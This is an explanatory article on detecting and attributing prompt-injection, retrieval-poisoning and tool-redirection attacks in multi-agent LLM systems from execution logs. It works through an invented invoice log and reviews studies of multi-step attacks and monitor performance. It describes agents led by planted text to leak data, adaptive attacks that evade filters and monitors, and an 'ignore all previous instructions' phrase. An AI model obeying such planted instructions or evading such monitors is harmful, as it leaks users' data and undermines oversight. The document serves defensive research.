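# Detecting and attributing attacks in multi-agent LLM systems from their execution logs

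## Tool-using agents, their logs and three ways of attacking them

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Used as a chatbot, it can only answer in words. An agent is a language model running in a loop that can call tools and send messages to other agents. At each step, the model reads the text so far and writes either an answer or a request for an action. If it requests an action, ordinary software carries it out and appends the result to the text, and the model runs again. In an example from *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot can write a travel plan, while an agent can check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel.

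A tool call is a model's request for an action. It names an outside function, such as a search or an e-mail service, and gives the arguments, such as a query or an address and a message. The model writes the request, and the surrounding software executes it with whatever permissions the developer gave that agent. A retrieval step is a tool call that searches a collection of documents or the agent's memory, which consists of notes it has kept from earlier runs. The best matches go into the model's context, which is all the text the model reads next.

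In a multi-agent system, several agents with separate roles delegate work and pass results to one another. A delegation is a message in which one agent gives another a task. The second agent does the task with its own tools and permissions. Usually one agent, a planner or orchestrator, splits up the user's request and assembles the answers. Common standards now exist for connecting agents to tools and to one another. Anthropic proposed the Model Context Protocol, which covers tools, in November 2024, and Google proposed the Agent-to-Agent Protocol, which covers messages between agents, in April 2025. Kong and colleagues classify communication by whether an agent is interacting with the user, another agent, or the environment of tools and data.

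### Data and instructions in one text

Engineers have met the underlying security problem before. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes the fix as a new signalling system that moved the commands to a separate channel and was standard by the 1980s. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of the database's command language into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the command in advance and leaving a slot for the user's input, so the database engine cannot treat that input as a command.

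Language models have no such slot. The developer's instructions, the user's request, a web page and another agent's message all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model only predicts the next token. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV against a list of requirements. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The recruiter regards the CV as data, but the model may follow the hidden line. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is indirect when the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later read.

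Developers try to separate instructions from data by marking outside content as data and training models to give the developer's and the user's instructions priority over anything that looks like an instruction elsewhere. These measures can make attacks harder, but the marks are themselves text in the context, and a model's tendency to treat marked text as data is learned. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy of the kind SQL injection has. This conclusion is based on how models work, and better training could still make successful attacks rare. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications for the third year running, although the number of recorded incidents remains fairly low.

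If some injections will get through, someone has to find them afterwards, and that takes a record.

### An example log

An execution log records, in time order, a run's requests, messages between agents, tool calls with their arguments, tool results and, if the operator keeps it, the agents' written reasoning. David C advises operators to log enough to identify suspicious activity, which may mean the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. He adds that attackers usually need several tries, so failed tool calls can be an early sign of an attack.

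The operating system of a computer running agents can keep a second, lower-level log of which process started which, which files each process read or wrote, and which network addresses it contacted. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems*, point out that neither log can replace the other. The operating system's log doesn't record an agent's role or the task another agent gave it, and an agent's log can miss what a tool did to files and network connections after the call. The example below is an invented agent-level log, much shorter than a real one.

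**Invented example log: the Norden invoices**

| Entry | Who acts | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | User to planner | The user asks for the total of open invoices from the supplier Norden, to be e-mailed to finance@firm.example. |
| E2 | Planner to research agent | The planner asks for the invoices. |
| E3 | Research agent, search tool | The search returns document D7, which contains the sentence that copies of all invoices must go to archive@norden-billing.example. |
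| E4 | Research agent to planner | The research agent reports the total and repeats the sentence from D7 as a supplier requirement. |
| E5 | Planner to mail agent | The planner orders the mail agent to send the total to finance and the copies to the archive address. |
| E6 | Mail agent, e-mail tool | The mail agent sends the total to finance@firm.example. |
| E7 | Mail agent, e-mail tool | The mail agent sends the copies to archive@norden-billing.example. |

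Suppose that Norden never asked for any copies, and that an outsider planted D7 and controls the archive address. None of this appears in the log, but the attack's route does. D7 is the injection source, the outside item that carries the attacker's content. E3 is the injection point, the entry at which that content first reaches an agent's context. From there the attack chain, the ordered messages and tool calls that carry out the attacker's aim, runs through E4 and E5 to E7. E6 is not part of the chain because that e-mail is exactly what the user asked for, even though the order for it came in the same message as the order for the copies.

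Anyone who reads such a log has two tasks. Detection means deciding whether the run contains an attack. Attribution means establishing where the attack entered and what part each agent or tool played in it, which involves several different questions.

### Three attacks that overlap

Instruction hijacking occurs when text from an untrusted source makes an agent pursue a task its user did not set. One example is the recruiter's model that approves a candidate because the candidate told it to.

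In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants content in a collection or memory that an agent searches, and the content changes the agent's conclusions or actions. The attacker can plant it long before the run in which the harm appears.

In tool redirection, the agent sends a call, or the data in it, to a tool or destination that the task did not require. The attacker may supply a false address or write a tool description that leads the agent to choose the attacker's tool over the proper one.

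The Norden log contains all three attacks. The planted document changes the research agent's information about what Norden requires (E4), which is retrieval poisoning. The planner then takes on a task the user never gave it (E5), which is hijacking, and the invoice copies are sent to an address unrelated to the task (E7), which is redirection. The sentence in D7 is hard to classify even on its own. It is worded as a statement about the supplier's rules, so the research agent could treat it as a fact to report, and it becomes an instruction only when the planner acts on it.

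The attacks also occur separately. If the outsider had planted an invoice with an inflated amount, the agents would have done the user's task but sent finance a wrong total. That is poisoning without hijacking, and every e-mail would have gone to the right address. A hidden line in a web page that gets an agent to praise a product in its summary hijacks the agent without changing any stored collection or misdirecting any tool call. An attacker could also receive the total on its way to finance by providing a mail tool with a false description, which says that all invoice traffic must pass through it. The task and the recipient would still be the ones the user chose. An investigator who looks only for strange goals would miss the planted invoice and the attacker's mail tool.

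Other classifications divide the field differently. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, has a separate top ten for agents. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, it includes "Agent Goal Hijack", "Memory and Context Poisoning" and "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", which correspond roughly to the three attacks here. The tool category matches least well, because it includes misuse caused by an ambiguous prompt or excessive permissions, with no attacker present, and OWASP puts compromised tools under a separate supply-chain heading.

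*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) sorts attacks by the channel through which the text arrives. Paul and Nandy tested 14 kinds of injection, with 50 different texts each, on a system of six agents that analyses financial documents. Instructions inside retrieved documents made an agent overstep its role in 48% of attempts, instructions inside tool descriptions in 42%, and instructions passed on in a compromised agent's answer in 36%. These figures are poor guides to current systems because each is the highest rate among three models from 2024. The list of channels should stay useful for longer. The Norden attack uses two of them, entering through a retrieved document at E3 and travelling on as an agent's answer at E4, where a filter on outside content no longer covers it.

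### From system audit logs to agent logs

People were searching records for intruders long before language models existed. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) describes a customer whose audit records came from its mainframes' accounting data. The records went mostly to data-processing staff, seldom to anyone responsible for security, and served mainly to catch unauthorised access to files. The company predicted that better access controls would make audit data more necessary, since the data would be almost the only means of detecting actions that are "authorized but excessive". It proposed establishing what was normal for each user (the hours, the volume of data, the programs) and looking for departures from it.

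That description fits the mail agent well, since it has permission to send e-mail and sends one at E7. The 1980 report acknowledged that no satisfactory statistical test would detect small misuses by an authorised user, such as extracting two records too many. One extra e-mail from an agent whose whole job is e-mail would probably also go undetected if the investigator only counts e-mails.

Later work relied on the connections between events. *SoK*, a 2023 survey of system auditing by Inam, Chen and colleagues, describes how investigators used to piece together log entries by hand, and how newer tools turn the log into a provenance graph, whose nodes are things such as processes and files and whose edges are the recorded interactions between them. Investigators can then trace backwards from a suspicious event to its causes, or forwards from an intrusion to the damage. The survey credits a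 system called BackTracker with the first use of this idea to investigate break-ins. *Minos* (2026) defines the backward search as one that starts from an alert and follows causal dependencies back towards the root cause, aiming to recover every event that belongs to the attack and as few others as possible.

*SherAgent* (Li, Shen et al., 2026) describes a typical case from the security centre of a large internet company. An alert fired when a Python program contacted a malicious address. Working backwards, the investigation found that a download tool had fetched an archive containing what looked like a plain text document, which someone had renamed to make it a runnable script. The logs record each event as a source, a target, a relationship between them and a time. The record of the script's execution was missing, so a search that only followed recorded links ended at harmless system programs.

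The same procedure works on the Norden log. The alert is E7, an e-mail with invoice copies to an unfamiliar address. The order to send it is in E5, the supposed requirement behind that order is in E4, and the sentence that led to the requirement is in D7, which arrived at E3. The tracing is easy here because the log is short and the address appears in every entry on this path. Cai and colleagues name several features that agents have and conventional services lack, and three of these features make the search harder in a real log.

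One difficulty is that the logs contain free text. In a system log, a file that one process writes and another reads has the same identifier in both records. D7 and E4 are linked only by their wording. If the research agent had written that Norden "needs its usual copies" and left the planner to look up the address, an investigator would have to judge whether the two passages mean the same thing. Cai and colleagues use a language model for part of this reading, which introduces errors of its own.

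Agents also make probabilistic decisions, because most models choose each token partly at random. A document that influences an agent in one run may not influence it in the next, so a replay in which the research agent ignores D7 does not rule out that D7 influenced it in the original run. Inam and colleagues explain that system logs rarely show what happens inside a process, so an investigator must assume that each output depends on every earlier input, and the number of possible causes grows rapidly. For a language model this assumption is almost literally true, because the whole context goes into every prediction. The log proves that the planner's context held both the user's request and the research agent's report when it wrote E5, but an investigator has to infer which of them produced which half of the order, which is easy in this case.

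The last is delegated authority. The mail agent never saw D7. It received an order from the planner, whose orders it is designed to carry out, and the planner had relied on a research agent whose reports it had good reason to use. Security engineers call a program that lends its privileges to someone who lacks them a confused deputy, and David C thinks language models are better understood as deputies that can always be confused. He cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This is easy to apply to a single agent reading a stranger's e-mail. In the Norden system, the rule would have to apply to the planner, which read only the research agent's report, and this would be possible only if there were a record that part of E4 came from D7.

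## Why a check on one message can miss an attack that the log shows

Many security filters read one item at a time, such as a retrieved document, a message between agents or a tool call that an agent is about to make. A filter that inspects E7 in the Norden log finds only the mail agent sending an e-mail with invoice copies. The argument for reading the log as a whole has four premises:

1. Some attacks consist of steps that are each acceptable alone.
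2. What makes these steps an attack is a relation between them, such as where a destination address came from.
3. A check that receives only one step cannot evaluate that relation.
4. A check that reads a log can evaluate it, if the log keeps the steps and the links between them.

Experiments give some evidence about such attacks and about the value of context. The limit on single-step checks has a short proof.

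### Harmless steps that add up to harm

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) built attacks of this kind automatically. In one example, an attacker asks an agent to compress an important document into a ZIP archive, then to delete the original because the archive makes it redundant, and finally to free disk space by deleting all ZIP files. Each request sounds like ordinary housekeeping, but together they destroy the document.

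In STAC (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining), a language model first plans a chain of two to six tool calls, all harmless except the last. A verifier runs the chain in a test environment and repairs any call that fails. Another model then writes innocent-sounding requests that would lead to every call before the last, and the target agent receives this invented conversation as its own history. A planner then talks to the agent for up to three turns to get it to make the last call, and a judge scores the result.

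This produced 483 cases in 66 simulated environments. Averaged over eight models, the attack eventually succeeded in 91.2% of cases, and only Magistral-Small stayed below 90%. The judge rated fewer than 2% of the attacker's requests as looking harmful. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the success rates may not hold for current agents.

STAC only partly supports the first premise. When Li and colleagues removed the invented history and asked for the same final goal in a single request, the attack still succeeded in 72.8% of 390 cases, compared with 95.1% with the full chain. Most of the attacks therefore didn't need the chain, which added about 22 percentage points. The attacks are designed so that the last call does the harm, so a good check on that call might catch some of them. STAC's attacker is the user of a single agent and knows its tools and data, whereas the outsider in the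 Norden case only plants a document. With real file and browser tools, where the attacker had to discover the data through tool calls, the success rate on 32 tasks was 35.5%, compared with 12.5% without prepared chains.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, studied a planner that splits one office request into three subtasks for other agents. In one scenario, an employee asks for customer data to be synchronised with a cloud dashboard so the board can view it on personal devices. The subtasks extract the records, reformat them and publish them to an external workspace. Each subtask is routine, but together they send personal data outside the company without the approval its policy requires. Two safety classifiers passed all 42 subtasks from 14 scenarios, but ten of the 14 plans met the criteria for an attack.

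Ahad and colleagues also offer a theorem that even a better classifier of single subtasks could not catch the attacks that these classifiers miss. The theorem assumes that each subtask is safe, and the main evidence for this is that the tested classifiers flagged none of them. However, when a language model judged the subtasks one at a time against company policy, at least one subtask scored 4 out of 5 in 12 of the 14 scenarios. For a whole plan, a score of 4 counted as a violation, so a stronger check on single subtasks might have caught many of these attacks. The paper proposes having a language model judge the whole plan instead. This judge flagged all ten attacks, but a plan counted as an attack only if the same judge called it unsafe.

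An attacker can split an attack across an agent's skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, as well as across tool calls. In *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026), the attacker makes small changes to several skills, and each change is harmless until the other altered skills run alongside it.

### Where an address came from

In the Norden run, the relation that matters involves the recipient of E7. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) calls an argument "authority-bearing" if changing its value can change who receives something, which resource the call uses, or on whose authority it runs. In an e-mail call, the recipient and the attachment are authority-bearing, while the subject and body are content. Developers can declare these roles for each tool. Otherwise, software has to infer them, and the paper's method missed about a quarter of the authority-bearing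 arguments in a test on 150 arguments from six outside connectors.

The origin of an argument alone doesn't determine whether the call is legitimate. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (2026), a study of agents that operate Android phones, treats where a value came from, whether the user approved the action, and whether the source is malicious as three separate questions. If the Norden user had written "send copies wherever the supplier wants them", the address would still have come from D7, but the user would have authorised E7. Agents often need to follow outside instructions in this way. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark for the observation that most third-party instructions are benign and helpful in practice.

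Detectors that only measure how much an outside text influenced an action can miss unauthorised actions. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested a causal score of this kind on matched pairs of authorised and unauthorised actions. With the threshold set so that no authorised action raised an alarm, the score caught 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with a Llama model and 18 of 48 with a Gemma model. A detector has to check both what led to an action and whether the user's request covered it.

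### Two runs with the same e-mail

In a hypothetical second Norden run, the archive really belongs to Norden, and D7 is a genuine notice with the same wording as before. The user knows about the archive and asks in E1 for the total to be sent to finance and copies of the invoices to archive@norden-billing.example. The agents then write exactly the same messages, so E2 to E7 are identical in both runs. E7 completes an attack in the original run but carries out the user's request in the second.

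Let f be any check that receives only E7. Its input is the same in both runs, so if f is deterministic, its output is too. If f(E7) is "attack", the check raises a false alarm in the second run, and if f(E7) is "no attack", it misses the attack in the original. This is true of any such check, from a list of forbidden words to the most capable language model. Randomness doesn't help, because a check that raises an alarm with probability p misses the attack with probability 1 − p and raises a false alarm with probability p. These two error probabilities add up to 1, as they would for random guessing.

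The same proof applies to any check that doesn't read E1, however many other entries it reads. In *ChainWatch*, Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026) propose a rule that raises an alarm when an agent reads sensitive data and a network call carries that data out within the next five steps. They have not yet tested the design on data, but the rule would treat the two runs alike because both search for invoices and then e-mail them.

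Suppose that in a third run the user asks only for the total, as in the original run, but D7 is genuine. Every entry is identical to the original, so nobody can tell from the log whether an outsider or Norden wrote the notice. In both cases, the log still shows that the user never asked for the copies.

Single-message checks can still be useful on average. If a share q of the runs containing this exact e-mail are attacks, a check that always gives the more likely answer is wrong in a share min(q, 1 − q) of them, which is small when nearly all or nearly none of these runs are attacks. Outside knowledge can also help. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) gives its detector the user's contact list, because whether forwarding a document is routine depends on who receives it, a fact "not recoverable from the step text alone". E7 would look suspicious if the contact list lacked the archive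 address, but if both Norden users have the same list, E7 would look suspicious in both runs.

### How much context helps

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors that see different amounts of a run. The benchmark has about 6,200 conversations between a user, an agent and its tools. In some, the user splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests, and in others a tool result contains an injected instruction. The table gives the AUC results with Gemma 4 as the monitor. AUC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.

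| What the monitor reads | What it rates | AUC, split-up requests | AUC, injected instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| The whole run so far | The intent of the tasks together | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| The whole run so far | The agent's current action | 0.95 | 0.99 |

With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless runs, the monitor that saw one message caught 82% of the injection attacks, and the monitor that rated the current action with the whole run in view caught 99.7%. Context made little difference to AUC for the split-up requests, and on injections it helped only when the monitor rated the current action. The monitor that rated the text of the conversation scored 0.52, probably because the harmless runs in this test also contained an injected instruction, which the agent had refused, so the monitor found an attack in both groups.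 The data were artificial, since a single Gemma model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated the tools.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain found a larger gap on their own artificial data. In *AgentDrift*, a simple classifier of surface features caught 88.0% of the attacks in which the agent served the attacker from the injection to the end of the run. It caught only 8.2% of the attacks in which the agent served the attacker for a step or two and then returned to its task, and 23.1% of those in which ordinary steps separated the injection from the harmful action. *DriftNet*, which reads the steps in order, caught 98.6% and 93.2% of these last two kinds, respectively. However, the data contain a shortcut, because looking up the names that occur in a run was enough to classify 86% of the runs correctly.

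More text can also make detection harder. Pramod and colleagues cite a finding by Arike and others that monitors often do better when they see less. *TRACE* (2026) describes how hard it is to pick out rare signs of danger in long, noisy records. According to *StepGuard* (2026), the guard model AgentDoG was better than its base model at judging complete runs but worse at judging single actions.

The defences that Li and colleagues tested against STAC are further evidence that access to the history isn't enough. All of them were additions to the agent's instructions. One asked a GPT-4.1 agent to weigh the harms and benefits of each call in light of the whole conversation. This lowered the attack's success rate on the first attempt from 87.4% to 58.6%, but the rate after three attempts was 86.7%, close to the 93.4% for an undefended agent. Asking the agent to summarise the user's overall intent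 left the rate after three attempts at 87.0%. A list of failures to avoid and a method of marking the user's text had almost no effect. ToolShield, which adds guidelines learned from earlier attacks in the same environments, did best, lowering the rate to 78.1%. In each case the agent under attack had to judge its own conversation. A separate monitor that reads the log might do better, but Li and colleagues did not test one against an attacker who adapts to it.

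### Catching the attack before E7

If D7 had contained an instruction for the reader to ignore all previous instructions and forward the invoices, a filter on retrieved documents could have removed it at E3, before any agent read it and without checking any earlier step. That would have kept the invoices inside the company, whereas an investigator who reads the log the next day can only explain how they left.

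The actual sentence in D7 is harder to filter because genuine suppliers write such sentences too. It helps if the filter also receives the user's request. *SpanGuard* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a passage gives the assistant a directive and, if so, whether the user's task authorises it. A directive that widens the set of recipients or the data involved counts as unauthorised, even if it asks for the same kind of action as the user did. This test could separate the two Norden runs at E3, since sending copies to the archive goes beyond the request in one run and matches it in the other. But the model's instructions also include the rule that a passage which is only data can never divert the assistant, and the model could classify the sentence in D7 as data.

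A check at E7 can also receive this context. *ToolFence* (2026) gives a judge one proposed call at a time, together with the user's request and labels showing whether each argument came from the user, a named tool or the model itself. The archive address would carry the user's label, which the judge treats as strong support, in the second run but not in the original. The request and the labels thus supply the relation that E7 alone lacks. The advantage therefore comes from context across steps, which a live check can also have and which a log can preserve for later.

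### Logs that lose the link

Some logs don't preserve the evidence of where an argument came from. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) finds an argument's origin by looking for an exact match, first in the user's input and then in earlier tool results. If neither contains the value, the method looks for a known source that a model may have transformed, and it treats unclear cases as untrusted. The method needs the text of the tool results. If the operator of the Norden system saved space by recording only that a search took place at E3, the archive address would first appear in E4, and an investigator could conclude that the research agent had invented it.

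An operator may have even less than that, since Narayan and colleagues point out that the Model Context Protocol doesn't require logging of tool calls. Even complete text has limits. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes a monitor that follows protected data through a list of registered calculations, but according to the paper, the monitor loses track when a model paraphrases the data.

### Attackers who know the detector

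In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Four of the twelve were filters that classify text as safe or unsafe. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of these filters and 71% of the time against the fourth. In a competition, over 500 participants found successful attacks in every scenario. One text that got past a filter resembled the sentence in D7 because it presented deleting a file as company policy for recording calendar changes. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

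Detectors that compare several steps are also vulnerable. MELON, another of the twelve, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear again. The attacks succeeded against it in 76% of cases, and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. One successful text told any automated system that was only summarising the file to ignore the instructions, so the harmful call would appear only in the real run.

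The same trick can work on a language model that reads the log, because the log contains the attacker's text. The outsider could add a sentence to D7 saying that finance has approved the archive, and the model would read it at E3, just as the research agent did. The high detection rates in *DriftNet* and in the main results of Pramod and colleagues come from attacks that were not designed to evade the monitor.

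The user's request is harder for an outsider to influence. If ordinary code compares the recipient of E7 with the addresses in E1, no wording in D7 can change the result. To get past this check, the outsider would have to plant a false amount for the agents to send to finance at E6, or wait for a user who lets Norden choose the address.

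## What it means to attribute an attack to an agent

Once someone compares E7 with the user's request and finds that nobody asked for the copies, the next question is which agent did it. In the Norden run, that question can mean at least six different things.

| Question | Answer in the Norden run |
|---|---|
| Where did the attacker's content enter? | At E3, when the search returned D7 |
| Who passed it on? | The research agent, in E4 |
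| Who first turned it into an order? | The planner, in E5 |
| Who carried it out? | The mail agent, in E7 |
| Who planted it? | Unknown, because the log starts after the planting |
| Who is accountable? | Depends on facts outside the log |

The first four answers come straight from the log, provided each entry names the right agent. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao et al., 2026) argues that nobody can settle responsibility before knowing which agent produced which text. The paper considers the case where someone has pasted a system's answer into a report and the log is gone. Its method gives each agent a secret key that slightly biases its choice of words, so an auditor who holds the keys can work out which agent wrote each passage. This assumes every agent applies its key honestly. The method identifies only the writer, so it would attribute the archive sentence in E4 to the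 research agent but would not trace it back to D7.

In threat intelligence, the branch of security that studies attackers, attribution usually means naming the person, group or state behind an attack. In the Norden case, evidence of the attacker's identity would be in places such as the upload records of the document collection and the registration of the domain norden-billing.example. This kind of attribution is largely independent of attributing the attack to an agent. The firm could trace D7 through every agent without learning who wrote it, and if it did identify the outsider, it would still have to work out which agent to change.

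Accountability depends on what each agent was supposed to do and who decided that. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) discusses a travel agent that proposes a purchase above its spending limit. The paper treats this mainly as a failure of the agent and its authority if the system represented the limit correctly. If a valid rule was missing from the information the agent worked with, the fault may lie in that information instead. In our example, if the firm told the planner to send invoices only to approved addresses, the planner broke that rule at E5. If nobody gave it such a rule, whoever configured the planner is more accountable. Entries E1 to E7 would be identical in both cases.

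### Three grades of evidence

An investigator who writes that "E7 came from D7" could be making any of three claims:

1. Occurrence: a string used in the action also appears in an earlier record.
2. Citation: the agent's own account of the action names that record.
3. Influence: the record changed the action.

The archive address in E7 also appears in D7. A model is unlikely to produce that exact address by chance, so the match is good evidence that the address came from D7. A match on a common string, such as a date that appears in ten documents, would be weaker evidence. The match doesn't show why the planner ordered the copies. If the planner had standing instructions to archive every invoice, it might have sent copies somewhere anyway and taken only the address from D7.

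The Norden log contains no formal citations. If the planner had written "basis: D7" next to its order, an investigator could report that the planner cited D7, but the citation would still be model-generated text and could be wrong or incomplete.

Influence is harder to establish. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of an action from something that merely occurred alongside it. They call for a counterfactual test, which replays the step with the suspected record removed or changed. They analysed ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs, to show how counting can mislead. Of the successful attacks whose route they could label, 84.9% had arrived in responses from outside services rather than in local files. Because 84.6% of all labelled tasks delivered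 their attack that way, the high share is not evidence that agents handle such responses poorly. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they found no clear difference between the two routes (odds ratio 1.15, interval 0.63 to 2.02).

Evidence that meets one grade doesn't always meet the grades below it. An agent may paraphrase a document that influenced it, so that its output shares no string with the document. An agent can also cite a document that made no difference to what it did.

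### When a correct answer has no support

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models respect the limits of the first two grades when they investigate a log. The runs came from AgentDojo Banking, a simulated bank in which an agent with 11 tools handles requests such as paying a bill. Before each tool call, the agent had to write a short explanation and list the inputs it relied on, using local identifiers such as "in-3". A fixed rule looked for one action and one string in each of 96 saved runs, half of them without an attack; for example, it might select a transfer and the account number in it. The rule found nothing suitable in 32 runs, which left 64 cases from 13 tasks.

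For each case, the investigating model answered three questions. Does the string appear in the user's request? Which earlier outside records contain it? Which of those records did the agent cite? Let H(s, a) be the set of outside records that contain the string s and precede the action a. The answer to the last question is then

J(s, a) = H(s, a) ∩ {records that the agent's identifiers refer to}.

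In one case, a bill contained the recipient's account number, and the agent cited "in-3" when it made the transfer. An investigator can see the number in the bill, but needs the table that links "in-3" to the bill to say that the agent cited it. Yun and colleagues withheld this table in one condition and supplied it in another. They scored each answer against what the supplied evidence justified, so without the table the right answer was often that the evidence was insufficient.

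The answer depended on the table in 28 of the 64 cases. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave these results:

| Model | Table supplied? | Supported findings | Justified abstentions | Unsupported assertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 |
| Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 |
| Sonnet | No | 0 | 2 | 26 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 |

With the table, Luna's two remaining answers were wrong but asserted nothing unsupported. Without the table, 22 of Sonnet's 26 unsupported assertions and 12 of Luna's 21 were true according to the complete record. An evaluation that only compared answers with the truth would have counted these guesses as successes. Checking whether the models agreed would not have caught all of them either, because in 11 cases both gave the same true but unsupported answer.

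The agents' written accounts seem to have led the models to guess. In an earlier comparison on the same cases, both models correctly declined to name a citation in all 64 when they received only the tool log. When Yun and colleagues added the agent's account but no table, Luna made 27 unsupported assertions and Sonnet made 28. The account did not help either model find where a string occurred.

A short program that matched strings and looked up identifiers gave the justified answer in every case and condition. An investigator can therefore use ordinary code for occurrence and citation, and keep the language model for questions that require interpretation. The evidence comes from a single simulated bank, with one answer per model and condition, and it doesn't show how often real logs lack such tables.

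The study did not reach the third grade either. Yun and colleagues tried removing an input to see whether the harmful action would disappear, but only one case was suitable. The action did not recur in two replays without the input, but it also did not recur in two unchanged replays, so the test was uninformative. Citations were also unreliable in a separate trial with stronger attack texts. In all four incidents it produced, the agent's list of inputs for the harmful action omitted the one that carried the attack, although in two of them the agent had cited that input earlier.

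### Finding the agent and step behind a failure

Most research on blaming agents concerns ordinary failures. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs in which a multi-agent system failed to answer a question correctly. The logs come from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of them, each for a particular question, and the other is Magentic-One, a hand-designed, general-purpose system with five agents.

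The task in the benchmark is to find the "decisive error" in a failed run. An agent's mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would make the run succeed, with everything before it unchanged and the later actions allowed to adjust. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts.

This definition describes an experiment, but three experts applied it by reading the logs. This took them about 84 hours in total. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before the three discussed them and agreed on an answer.

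Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of using a language model to find the agent and step at fault. In "all-at-once", they gave the model the whole log and asked for both. In "step-by-step", they showed it one step at a time and stopped when it reported a mistake. In "binary search", they asked it which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated the question on the chosen half. The table averages GPT-4o's results over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

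| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The method that was best at naming the agent was worse than chance at naming the step. The best step accuracy was less than three percentage points above chance, and for the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had a step accuracy close to zero.

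GPT-4o is an old model, and results have improved since. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, list the best published step accuracies as 52% for the algorithm-generated systems and 28% for the hand-built one. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy on both parts among the methods it compares, so the best accuracies may now be higher. Better models alone have not been enough to make step attribution reliable. When *ReCast* (2026) ran the step-by-step method with GPT-5.6 Luna on Who&When and another benchmark, TraceElephant, accuracies ranged from 16% to 32%.

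Naagarajan and Streif also compare the three GPT-4o methods with a rule that always names the last step. The rule is right in 12% of the hand-built system's logs, while the best of the three methods is right in 8.8%.

Accuracy is much higher on artificial failures. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When with 12,326 labels, inserts one known error into each run. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical model on the words and letter sequences in each log entry, and it found the exact step in 90.9% of the 6,257 failures with text logs. On natural failures, the same method found the step in 27.1% of cases in TraceElephant and 37.5% in CatchBench, which reuses 126 of the Who&When logs. The natural collections are much smaller, so the method had less to learn from, but inserted errors also seem easier to recognise. The method still found 86.8% of them after Duan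 and colleagues hid the content words and the task. On agent software it had not seen in training, it was right in 49.0% of cases, about the same as always naming the last step (49.4%). *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one of the benchmark's eight text systems, the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the inserted error, which makes the error easy to locate.

A natural failure may not have a single correct attribution. Naagarajan and Streif replayed failed runs of a customer-service agent to find the action after which the goal could no longer be reached, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent had given up while the task was still possible, so the "decisive step" was a labelling convention. In another collection, 81% of 143 logs contained more than one annotated error.

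### Failures without an attacker

These results are only a partial guide to attacks, partly because only a failed run can contain a decisive error. In the Norden run, finance receives the correct total at E6, as the user asked. If Z measures success at the user's task, the run has not failed and contains no decisive error. An investigator would first have to count the leaked copies as a failure, which requires someone to have already detected the attack.

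The answer format in Who&When is another problem, because it consists of an agent and a step at which that agent made a mistake. The attack began with D7, which is not an agent, and the research agent made no mistake by receiving D7 in a search result. A method could correctly name E4 or E5 and still not identify the injection source.

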